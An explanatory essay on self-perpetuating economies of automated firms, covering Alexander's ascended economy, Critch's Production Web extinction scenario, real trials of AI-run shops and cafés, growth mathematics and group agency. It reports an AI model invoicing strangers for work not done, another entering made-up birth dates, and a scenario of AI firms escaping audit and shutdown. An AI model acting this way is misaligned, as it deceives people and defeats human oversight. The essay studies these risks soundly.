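# What alignment could mean for self-perpetuating economies of automated firms

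## The idea of an economy run by automated firms

An automated firm is a business in which AI systems and machines make the decisions and do the work, with little or no human involvement. If enough of these firms traded with one another, they might produce everything they needed to continue, including ore, electricity, robots, computer chips, and the AI systems to run the firms that replace them. That would be a self-perpetuating economy. None exists, and whether one could is an open question.

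The idea matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because that study usually starts with one AI system and the people it serves. Nobody is in charge of an economy, and even today it isn't obvious whom an economy serves.

### Firms, principals and alignment

A firm buys things (labor, materials, electricity, the use of a building), uses them to make something and sells it. The owners put up the money and keep whatever remains after the bills. In a company with many shareholders, the owners don't run it day to day. They elect a board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and appoints the chief executive, whom it can dismiss if things go badly. Managers decide what to make, what to charge, whom to hire and which suppliers to use, and workers do the rest of the work.

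Machines could in principle take over any of these roles. Factories have replaced workers with machines for two centuries. Automating a manager means giving an AI system the authority to set prices, place orders and direct any remaining employees. Automating the board means letting software judge how well the managing software is doing, and replace it. Ownership is less straightforward. A fund can own a firm and an algorithm can run the fund, but people normally put the money into the fund, so they ultimately have a claim on the firm, however many intermediaries there are. It is less clear whether the ultimate owners must always be human.

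In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a body. A chief executive is the agent of the shareholders, and a broker is the agent of a person selling a house. Agents tend to know more than their principals and to want slightly different things, and much of company law exists because of that. Single-agent alignment is the degree to which one AI system, acting as an agent, does what its principal wants.

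"Wants" is the important word there. Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents, gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and published the results in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. This arguably followed the instruction, but nobody at Bottleneck Labs wanted it, and the company voided the invoices at once. Alignment also differs from competence, so an AI shopkeeper that orders far too much bread is bad at its job but not necessarily misaligned.

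A firm has layers of principals, with managers answering to the board and the board answering to the shareholders. As long as people fill the top layer, we can ask them what they want. If AI systems fill every layer, each could serve the one above it perfectly, and it would still be unclear what purpose the firm serves.

### The battery company

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave this worry its usual name in his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*. He had already used the phrase in a review of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of copied human minds. Readers doubted that the idea made sense, so he wrote the essay to explain it.

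The example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The battery's inventor believes technology can improve human life. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a large yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone connected with it wants the profit or the battery for the sake of something else.

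Now the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a business-running program. Each change raises profits, and an ordinary board could plausibly approve it. The only human purposes the company still serves are those of the mother with the car and perhaps a few shareholders. Then an investment fund controlled by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials from one company to another. The company now serves no purpose except creating more business. Alexander then imagines the same thing happening everywhere, with automated banks lending to automated companies that supply other automated companies. Mines open, factories go up, and the economy grows by every usual measure.

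This sequence doesn't require any machine to disobey or any person to want the result. Alexander saw a difficulty with the second point. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should trace back to some human demand. Who would pay to set up a loop of firms that serves nobody? Ownership should trace back to people in the same way, although Alexander follows that claim with "is this right?"

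The exceptions would have to come about by accident. A closed loop might form unplanned, as in Alexander's example of a steel company and a robot company that need only each other. Or a supply chain might grow so long that small mismatches add up. If each of a hundred layers is slightly off from what the layer below it needs, the hundredth could be very far off. In a comment on the essay, a reader called Graeme made the point about customers more strongly, arguing that seven billion people with wants create a great deal of economic inertia. Even if AI made nearly all of them obsolete as workers, he argued, the first owners of AI would remain as a few million exceptionally rich buyers.

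Alexander argued that automating companies would turn the political problem of regulating corporations into the technical problem of aligning AI, and he thought this would be a change for the worse. Governments restrain companies by law, and companies look for loopholes, often successfully. The people who run companies also have scruples, but an automated company would have only the scruples that somebody had built into it. Alexander did not expect such an economy to arise, because a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anybody had time to build an economy around it.

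### Economic displacement and the Production Web

Four years later, the idea appeared in a technical research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). ARCHES describes ways AI could lead to human extinction and twenty-nine lines of research that might help prevent it. It lists the "economic displacement of humans" among the dangerous social conditions, meaning that most people have nothing left to bargain with for the survival of the species.

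In Critch and Krueger's scenario, AI systems gradually replace human workers until non-human entities do most of the trading and consuming. They call this bleak for many people but not in itself a threat to human survival. The danger begins with what they call autonomous corporations. Idealists might set up the early ones, hoping to make finance or supply chains more transparent or efficient. Later ones might move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them could sustain itself and expand without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage", roughly the influence people have over a company because it needs something from them. Critch and Krueger credit the idea to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that machines could come to hold this sort of power.

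A machine economy that people could no longer stop would use up resources and give off waste as side effects, and humans survive only within a fairly narrow range of conditions. The outcome is therefore hazardous by default, unless the leading corporations coordinate to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Many separate parties would have launched the pieces of this economy, so no one would be responsible for the safety of the whole. Critch and Krueger say they are not predicting any of this.

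Alexander emphasizes that the ascended economy would be enormous yet serve no purpose that anybody holds. Critch and Krueger focus instead on people's bargaining power, and on whether there will still be air and water once people have lost that power.

The following year, Andrew Critch turned the argument into a story called the Production Web, told in three versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems and no single dominant one.

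In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that hold back fall behind. The mostly automated companies negotiate faster, and they begin to trade with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One company in this network then develops an engineering assistant that can, among other things, upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of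 these companies have replaced their human workers with software and robots, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. The human board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Courts don't help, because antitrust law targets harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to people's basic needs, to shut down. People die out as they run short of farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which the machines need.

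The other versions change who does what, and when:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that goes first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Software that follows | An engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software | A management assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software | As in 1a |
| Money | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and handle the companies' business |
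| Governments | Lose sight of what the companies are doing | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and strict ones loosen theirs or lose significance |
| Outcome | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Version 1c is perhaps the most uncomfortable, because its institutions respond sensibly. Banks keep up and regulators ask for the right documents. People even ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

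In all three, companies face competitive pressure to produce, so a company that keeps people in a job loses ground to one that automates it, whichever job is automated first. Critch calls this kind of pattern, which runs its course no matter who carries out each step, a "robust agent-agnostic process". Researchers have since disputed whether the story could happen if each company's AI were aligned with the company's owners.

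In one important sentence of the story, Critch stipulates that the web becomes able to operate with no input from companies outside it. Competitive pressure explains why a firm would get rid of its human managers, but not why the firms that did so would need nothing from anybody else.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which an AI system runs a real business. Most of the published trials involve Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that also operates a platform for autonomous companies and so has a stake in the idea. But it has mostly reported losses, which makes the results easier to trust.

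Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first experiment in the series. The AI company and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small self-service shop in an office lunchroom for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs stocked the fridge. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

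By December 2025 the shop had newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London, and its weeks of losses had largely stopped, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). It also had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had the same blind spots, which is a bad sign for plans to automate both a manager and its supervisor. Procedures did help, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

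Anthropic suspected that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius acted as an agent for every customer, at the expense of the principal it was supposed to serve.

In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna picks the stock and sets the prices at a boutique, Andon Market. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described it as effectively the chief executive. Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) reported that Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. In August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss one worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of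 the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

A Google Gemini agent called Mona opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. It set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and that within weeks it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Some of that spending was setup cost, and Andon Labs hoped results would improve, but by November they had not. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running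 the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue, leaving nothing for other expenses.

Online businesses can avoid the need for physical work, but they have not done better. The seven models that Bottleneck Labs let act on their own for 72 hours earned nothing and cost about $2,800 in computing fees, and almost all of them were idle most of the time. At the end of November, Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models start five businesses each in a trial called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. All fifteen businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of twelve sales, about $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, before the cost of computing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales but lost more, mainly because it advertised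 heavily. Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

Three days is a very short trial, and a new business run by a person would probably be losing money at that point too. Still, the results contrast with what the same models can do when somebody else defines the job. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the same model that lost an average of $203 per business in the three-day trial a few weeks later. Simulated businesses are easier too. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running vending machines, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 in the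 bank. The models seem to be weaker at finding something that strangers will pay for.

Machines, by contrast, already trade with each other on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents posted goods for sale on behalf of Anthropic employees, made offers on other people's goods and closed deals, all without human involvement once the market opened. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market and had the goods exchanged in only one. Every agent acted for a person who owned or wanted the goods, which would not be the case in a self-perpetuating economy.

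Not everyone at the AI companies expects firms to run without people. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in their own names, picture AI entering the organization chart beneath, beside and between human staff. They also foresee giant AI holding companies alongside a larger number of small firms, according to a Korean summary of the essay, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026).

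The trials have automated only the manager's role, and imperfectly. People still acted as the owner and the board. They supplied the money and set the goals, and the staff overseeing the project took back control when Claudius mistakenly announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. People also did any physical work.

Mining, chipmaking, power generation and construction come earlier in the supply chain and are the furthest from automation. None of these trials tried to automate them. Critch's web begins with materials, construction and utilities, but real automated firms have begun at the other end of the chain, with snacks, tote bags and funeral programs. They buy everything earlier in the chain from companies staffed by people.

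## When a group of firms can sustain itself without people

If people stopped supplying Andon Market or the Stockholm café, both would run out of stock within days. A self-perpetuating economy would carry on, because it would have closure. A network of firms has closure if it makes every essential input that isn't freely available. Sunlight is freely available, and ore in the ground more or less is too, but ore at a factory isn't, because someone or something has to mine and deliver it.

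A closed network can still run down if it makes too little of what it needs. Whether it makes enough can be calculated, and economists had worked out most of the mathematics by 1950.

### Steel and robots

The simplest case is Alexander's pair of companies, from the essay on Slate Star Codex. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other makes steel with mining robots. Alexander gave no quantities, so suppose that making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.3 robots, and that making a robot uses up 0.5 units of steel and 0.1 robots. (Using up 0.3 robots means wearing out three robots for every ten units of steel.)

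These figures form an input-output matrix when written as a grid with one column per product. The economist Wassily Leontief estimated much larger ones for real economies in the 1940s. In 1949 David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a test for whether an economy with a given matrix can produce more of everything than it uses up. It can if all the leading principal minors of I − A are positive, where A is the matrix and I is the identity matrix. With two products, steelmaking has to use less than one unit of steel per unit of steel it makes, which it does, and (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1), or 0.72, has to be greater than 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

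Going around the loop once makes the inequality easier to see. It takes 0.3 robots to make a unit of steel. The steel company keeps 0.2 units to replace what it used, and the other 0.8 is enough for 1.6 robots. The robot company keeps a tenth of those and has 1.44 left. So 0.3 robots have turned into 1.44, far more than the loop needs to sustain itself.

The matrix's largest eigenvalue, about 0.54, determines how fast the pair can grow. It is the share of output that goes to replacing inputs when the companies make their products in the best proportion, here 68 robots for every 100 units of steel. Making those 68 robots and 100 units of steel uses up 37 robots and 54 units of steel. If the companies put everything they make back into production, they grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85, each period, an increase of 85%.

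Now suppose each unit of either product also requires 0.4 units of labor, and workers consume 0.5 units of steel and 0.25 robots for every unit of labor they supply. If we count what workers consume as an input to production, each recipe requires another 0.2 units of steel and 0.1 robots.

| | Without workers | With workers |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used per unit of steel | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robots used per unit of steel | 0.3 | 0.4 |
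| Steel used per robot | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Robots used per robot | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Fastest growth per period | 85% | 19% |

(If the workers have to consume one period before they work, the 19% becomes about 14%.)

Both economies can sustain themselves, but the one with workers must feed them to do so. If the workers got nothing, they would stop working, and production would stop too, because every recipe requires labor. The workers also have some room to bargain, which nobody has in the economy without workers, since their consumption could rise by about 54% before growth stopped.

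The size of the gap between 85% and 19% depends on invented numbers and on the generous assumption that companies without workers get the same work done without using any extra resources. In practice they would need machines. If the machines that replaced a unit of labor used up more steel and robots than the worker had consumed, automation would slow growth.

### From two firms to a whole economy

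The mathematician John von Neumann had already solved a much more general problem, in a paper presented at Princeton in 1932 and translated into English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). His economy has any number of goods and any number of processes for making them. Running process i once uses up a quantity a_ij of good j and yields a quantity b_ij. A process can yield several goods at once, which takes care of machinery: a new lathe goes in, and a slightly worn lathe comes out along with the product. The problem is to find how intensively to run each process (x_i) so that the whole economy grows by the largest possible factor, α, without running short of anything. For every good j,

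α × Σ a_ij x_i ≤ Σ b_ij x_i

where each sum runs over all the processes. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that the recipes alone determine α, and that in equilibrium α equals the interest factor, meaning one plus the interest rate. It can be less than 1, in which case the economy shrinks whatever anybody does.

The same recipes also yield prices. In the steel example without workers, the interest rate is 85% a period and a robot trades for about 1.14 units of steel. These values don't depend on anyone's tastes, so firms with no human customers would still have a basis for charging one another.

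People appear in this model only as workers who consume the necessities of life. All income beyond that goes back into production. This is a poor description of the economies of the 1930s, or of any since, but it would be a very good description of a network of automated firms that made no payouts.

A payout is whatever a firm gives to people and does not reinvest, and an economy growing as fast as it can may have little to pay out. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) reviews the case of very large networks of processes with random recipes, in which the average process yields as much as it uses. Such an economy can expand only if it has more processes than goods. When processes greatly outnumber goods, the fastest-growing economy runs a small fraction of its processes and recycles almost every good completely, leaving little for consumption or waste. The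 paper also applies the model to the metabolism of *E. coli*.

A 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies von Neumann's method to real data. It uses US government tables for 398 sectors and figures on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out, and assumes that robots and data centers replace all human labor. With factories running as they do now, such an economy could double in about 1.2 years. If the labor were free, it would double in 1.1 years, so on these estimates the cost of replacing people barely slows growth. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 2.1 years.

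The mix of industries would be very different. Construction would grow from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods would disappear because no factory needs them as inputs. A later installment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that many of the things companies buy today are for their staff, such as lunches at a mining company, and those purchases would disappear too.

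These figures describe how fast a closed economy could grow. They are weaker evidence that one could exist, because the calculation assumes full automation from the start. This assumption is explicit in the series, which treats full automation as a question about technology. The tables are also coarse. Even with 398 sectors, a single row covers thousands of different products, so a network that lacked one essential chipmaking chemical would still look closed.

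A linear model also assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output, and that nobody invents a better production method. Von Neumann assumed, too, that natural resources never run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes that assumption. It has plants running around the clock, and still arrives at a doubling time of about 1.2 years after allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays.

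### Catalysts, cells and functions

Biologists came to the idea of closure by studying how life might have begun. In the early 1970s, Stuart Kauffman suggested that a mixture of molecules could sustain itself if the molecules helped to produce one another. Each would act as a catalyst, speeding up the reactions that produce some of the others without being consumed. Kauffman called this a collectively autocatalytic set, and the mathematicians Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later developed a formal theory of such sets.

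*Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) defines an autocatalytic set of reactions by two conditions. Every reaction must have a catalyst that either comes from the set or belongs to the "food set", the materials available from outside. The reactions must also be able to build every ingredient they use from the food set.

In an economy, raw materials are the food set and tools are the catalysts. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of a hand and a hammer joining two boards with a nail, and describes this as a loose use of "catalysis". A process whose only catalyst is human hands or judgment cannot belong to a set that sustains itself without people. Automating the process means finding another catalyst for it.

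This model is less strict than von Neumann's about quantities, since hammers never wear out and it doesn't matter how many there are. But it is stricter about ingredients. Von Neumann's recipes can use steel to make steel, as long as there is some steel to begin with. In an autocatalytic set, every ingredient has to trace back to raw materials, and only the catalysts can depend on each other in a circle.

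*The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) suggested that the whole economy might be an autocatalytic set. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) looked for such sets in simulated economies in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*. Each simulation begins with ten raw materials and creates new goods by combining up to four existing ones, until there are at least a thousand goods. Each good has a small, fixed chance of catalyzing the production of any other. Autocatalytic sets almost never appear when that chance is below 0.3%, and almost always do when it is above 0.6%. At 0.44%, when a typical good catalyzes the production of five or six others, about half the runs contain an autocatalytic set.

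When a self-sustaining set appears, it usually includes nearly everything in the economy. In one run, with a set of 1,101 production processes, Hordijk and Kauffman sampled a hundred smaller sets that could sustain themselves but would fail if they lost any one process. Even these had between about 360 and 470 processes. In another run, they removed processes one at a time. Most removals did little damage, but a few destroyed almost the entire set.

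If real economies resemble these simulated ones, Alexander's two-company loop is misleading. Closure would arrive late and all at once, and an economy that had automated most of its processes might still be far from able to run without people. But that resemblance is far from established, because the simulation assigns catalysts at random and contains no data about actual firms. It therefore doesn't justify Hordijk and Kauffman's conclusion that the results "strongly support" seeing the economy as an autocatalytic set. A researcher could test the approach by listing real products and the tools needed to make them, removing human labor, and computing which products could still be made.

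The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or "self-making", at about the same time as Kauffman introduced his. Their model was the living cell, in which a network of processes produces the components that keep those processes going. These components include the membrane, so a cell also makes its own boundary. A network of automated firms has no obvious equivalent of a membrane, and Varela himself doubted that the idea applied to human institutions.

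The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis, the idea of a system that produces its own components, to social systems. For Luhmann, the economy consists of payments, each of which enables the recipient to make another, and people are part of its surroundings. By this definition, today's economy is already closed and has no people in it, so his theory doesn't distinguish a street market from a self-perpetuating network of robot factories. It may be useful for describing an economy, but it makes no testable prediction here.

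The philosophers Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno used closure to explain what it means to have a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps maintain the body, and the body maintains the heart. By this standard, the function of the steel company in Alexander's loop is to keep the robot company going, while a toy factory that sold only to families would have no function in that loop. Removing a firm would test whether the network depended on it. Whether to call a firm's contribution to the network its function is a choice of definition, and it doesn't settle whether the network as a whole is good for anything.

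### Courts, money, grids and shareholders

The weak point in the definition of closure is "freely available". Suppose a network of automated firms makes all its own materials and machines but relies on human courts to enforce its contracts. The courts may charge very little, but they still depend on judges working. It seems better to call an input freely available only if it would remain after people stopped providing it. A network that could not trade without human courts would then fail the test, and people could stop it by denying it access to them.

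It's less clear that automated firms would need courts. They could demand payment in advance, hold deposits or refuse to deal with firms that had cheated before. If these methods worked, even slowly and expensively, the network could do without courts.

The firms probably depend even less on money. In von Neumann's model, prices are only ratios between goods, and firms could keep accounts in any unit they all accepted. Losing access to dollars wouldn't remove any steel or electricity, though it would be very disruptive for firms with debts and contracts in dollars.

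Steel mills and data centers stop without a power grid, but this physical input is easy to overlook. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities to the $27 trillion of private capital in the official figures, because private industry depends on them. A study of the firms' own books would have missed about a fifth of the capital they needed. The network isn't closed if people maintain the grid, but if robots maintain it with parts the network makes, the grid is another member of the network.

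These cases also show that closure depends on the time period considered. A factory with a full warehouse can run without people for an afternoon, and a well-built power grid might run for weeks without repairs. A network counts as closed only if it can keep running without people long enough for everything in it to wear out and need replacing.

Human shareholders differ because they take things out of the network. The economist Michio Morishima extended von Neumann's model in 1960 to include this kind of consumption. *Von Neumann System* sets out his version, in which workers spend all their wages and capitalists spend a share of their profits. Consumption by either group has much the same effect on growth. Suppose shareholders own the steel and robot companies and take about 36% of everything the companies make. The companies then grow at 19% a period, the same rate as the companies with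 workers. If the shareholders take nothing, growth rises to 85%, but production stops if the workers go unpaid.

A loop with human shareholders can therefore be closed, even if it makes them very rich. The law protects the shareholders, but if the firms can do without courts, the shareholders are relying on the firms to keep paying them anyway.

A speculative bubble keeps growing only while new money comes in from outside, though it can look like a closed loop because traders buy from other traders and nobody seems to need a final customer. Prices can also push each other up with no production at all. The Slate Star Codex essay mentions two bidding algorithms that raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Cutting off outside money would distinguish a bubble from Alexander's companies, because the bubble would burst while the companies went on exchanging steel for robots.

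### The argument from human demand

Alexander doubted that such loops would form except by accident, since every chain of companies should trace back to some human demand.

This explains how firms begin, but closure depends on what keeps them going. The first robots would have to come from outside the loop, and human customers may well have paid for them. Once the loop can replace its own robots, it no longer needs those customers, whatever they originally wanted. Alexander's battery company started out selling to drivers, and that history didn't prevent it from switching to trucks.

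An owner might also have an ordinary reason to build a loop on purpose. Someone who wants an enormous amount of industrial output in twenty years would do best to reinvest everything for most of that time. For years, the loop would be indistinguishable from one that served nobody. Human demand would still be behind it, because the owner would intend to take payouts later, but the owner would have to be alive and still in control then.

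Alexander accepted that someone might deliberately create a firm with its own purpose, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research. This seemed harmless to him as long as such firms held only a tiny share of the world's money, say 0.1%. But at the growth rates from the steel example, a fund that started with 0.1% of the economy and grew 85% a period, while the rest grew 19%, would own more than half of the economy after sixteen periods.

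So far AI agents have not formed a loop of this kind, even in an artificial world. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave groups of six agents a stock of "energy" that ran down daily and with every call to the underlying model, and let them send energy to one another. In a world with no work to do, the agents talked and held elections but made no transfers. In twelve worlds where they could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, they made 86 transfers, including loans and gifts that kept other agents alive. But all the new energy came from puzzles that the experimenters supplied. The agents earned 944 units and used roughly four times as much on staying alive and computing, so they lived mostly on their initial stock.

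An older objection is that an economy without final consumers would collapse. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that it wouldn't. He imagined machines replacing every worker but one, and said industry could go on using coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the mines were empty. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, called this sort of economy a "merry-go-round in thin air" and asked for whose sake it would produce. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, later quoted Tugan-Baranovsky's passage to ridicule it.

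The question is fair, but it doesn't show that the loop would stop. Firms would buy each year's coal and iron for the next year's production, as in von Neumann's model. Bukharin also argued that more machines must eventually mean more cloth and beer, which nobody would be there to buy, but automated firms could avoid this by not building textile mills and breweries. His claim that the loop would make no economic difference is true only if people's consumption is all that counts. The firms would still use up coal that nobody else could then burn.

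Luxemburg also reports a warning from the Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky that the growth of industries that supply other industries is easy to misread. Hundreds of businesses might contribute to a single shirt, including the railways and the makers of steam engines, but the shirt is still made for a person to wear. So a rising share of trade between firms does not by itself show that an economy has stopped serving people.

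Her stronger complaint is that Tugan-Baranovsky treated sums that work out on paper as proof that real economies behave the same way. He admitted that production goes wrong when industries grow out of proportion, and Alexander's companies show how quickly this can happen. Suppose they start with 100 units of steel and 100 robots, which is the wrong proportion, and try to use up everything they have each period. They make 308 units of steel and 77 robots, and then 59 units of steel and 592 robots. After that, at least 500 robots have to stand idle for lack of steel. Firms with any foresight would do better, but economies with consumers have the same problem. It's a reason to expect crises, but it doesn't show that human customers hold an economy together.

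The argument returned in February 2026, in a widely read piece of financial fiction from the research firm Citrini. In it, AI replaces office workers until the economy produces "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers. A financial collapse follows. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's reply. Citadel Securities argued that demand could collapse this way only if wages disappeared and the owners did nothing with their profits, whereas profits are always reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent.

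This seems right as a point about demand. But reinvestment sustains demand as well as the other three do, and a network that reinvested everything could have full order books without selling anything to humans.

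## Which single-agent concepts carry over to a network of firms

Researchers developed alignment and several related concepts for a single AI system, though many people would also call a network of firms misaligned if it no longer sold anything to humans. The single system has a principal and an objective. It may or may not be trying to do what the principal wants, and it may learn what people value. It may also be corrigible, which means that it accepts correction and shutdown. Each concept assumes something about the system that isn't always true of a network of firms.

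| Concept | What it assumes | Nearest counterpart in a network | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Someone whose wishes the system should follow | A government with authority over all the firms | Only if someone takes on the role |
| Objective | A consistent ranking of outcomes that guides behavior | An outcome the network reliably moves toward | In altered form |
| Intent alignment | A principal, and an agent that tries to do things | Whether the network's effects are good for people | No |
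| Learning human values | A learner that acts on what it has learned | Prices that respond to people's spending | In altered form, while people still spend |
| Corrigibility | A way to switch the system off, and safety once it is off | People's ability to stop or redirect production | In altered form |

### Who a network's principal could be

Even one AI system can have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists the developer, the organization that deploys the system, the operator and the end user. Their interests can conflict, and deciding whose come first is hard, but the parties with a claim on the system are at least identifiable.

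A network of firms has no list of principals. Each firm may have owners, but nobody hired the network. Combining the owners doesn't produce a principal, because the steel company's owners want steel to be expensive and the robot company's owners want it to be cheap. People also don't become principals just because the network affects them. A village downstream of a mine has interests that the mine should respect, but the villagers can't decide how much the mine digs unless the law gives them that right.

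The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, names three ways a person can become responsible for what an organization does: carrying out its actions, authorizing them, or designing the organization. A network's principal would probably have one of these roles. In a fully automated network, no person carries out the actions and nobody designed the whole system. Owners authorize only what their own firm does, but regulators, whom List also counts as authorizers, can permit or forbid something for every firm at once. So a government could act as the network's principal, but only if it took on that job and kept the power to do it.

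### When a group counts as an agent

An objective is what an agent acts to bring about. Researchers often write it as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to possible outcomes the agent prefers. We need to know whether a group is an agent before asking what its objective is.

List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. To find out whether a group meets these conditions, List borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether treating the group as an agent helps to explain what it does. Firms and states pass this test. Economists, for example, can predict a good deal about a firm by assuming that it wants profit. A random crowd, such as the pedestrians on a street, fails because economists would learn nothing by asking what it wants collectively.

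List also suggests that an organization is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, an automated firm is the same kind of agent on different hardware, and the concept of an objective applies to it fairly easily.

An economy is more organized than a crowd, since its firms adjust to one another through prices, but less organized than a firm. That may not be enough organization for single-agent concepts to apply, because a group can have contradictory views even when none of its members do. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

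| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The court can avoid this contradiction by voting only on liability, which would find the defendant not liable, or by voting on the two premises and deriving the verdict from them, which would find the defendant liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

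In their second example, the three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the company reasoned from its majority views, it would make a sacrifice that none of its members wanted.

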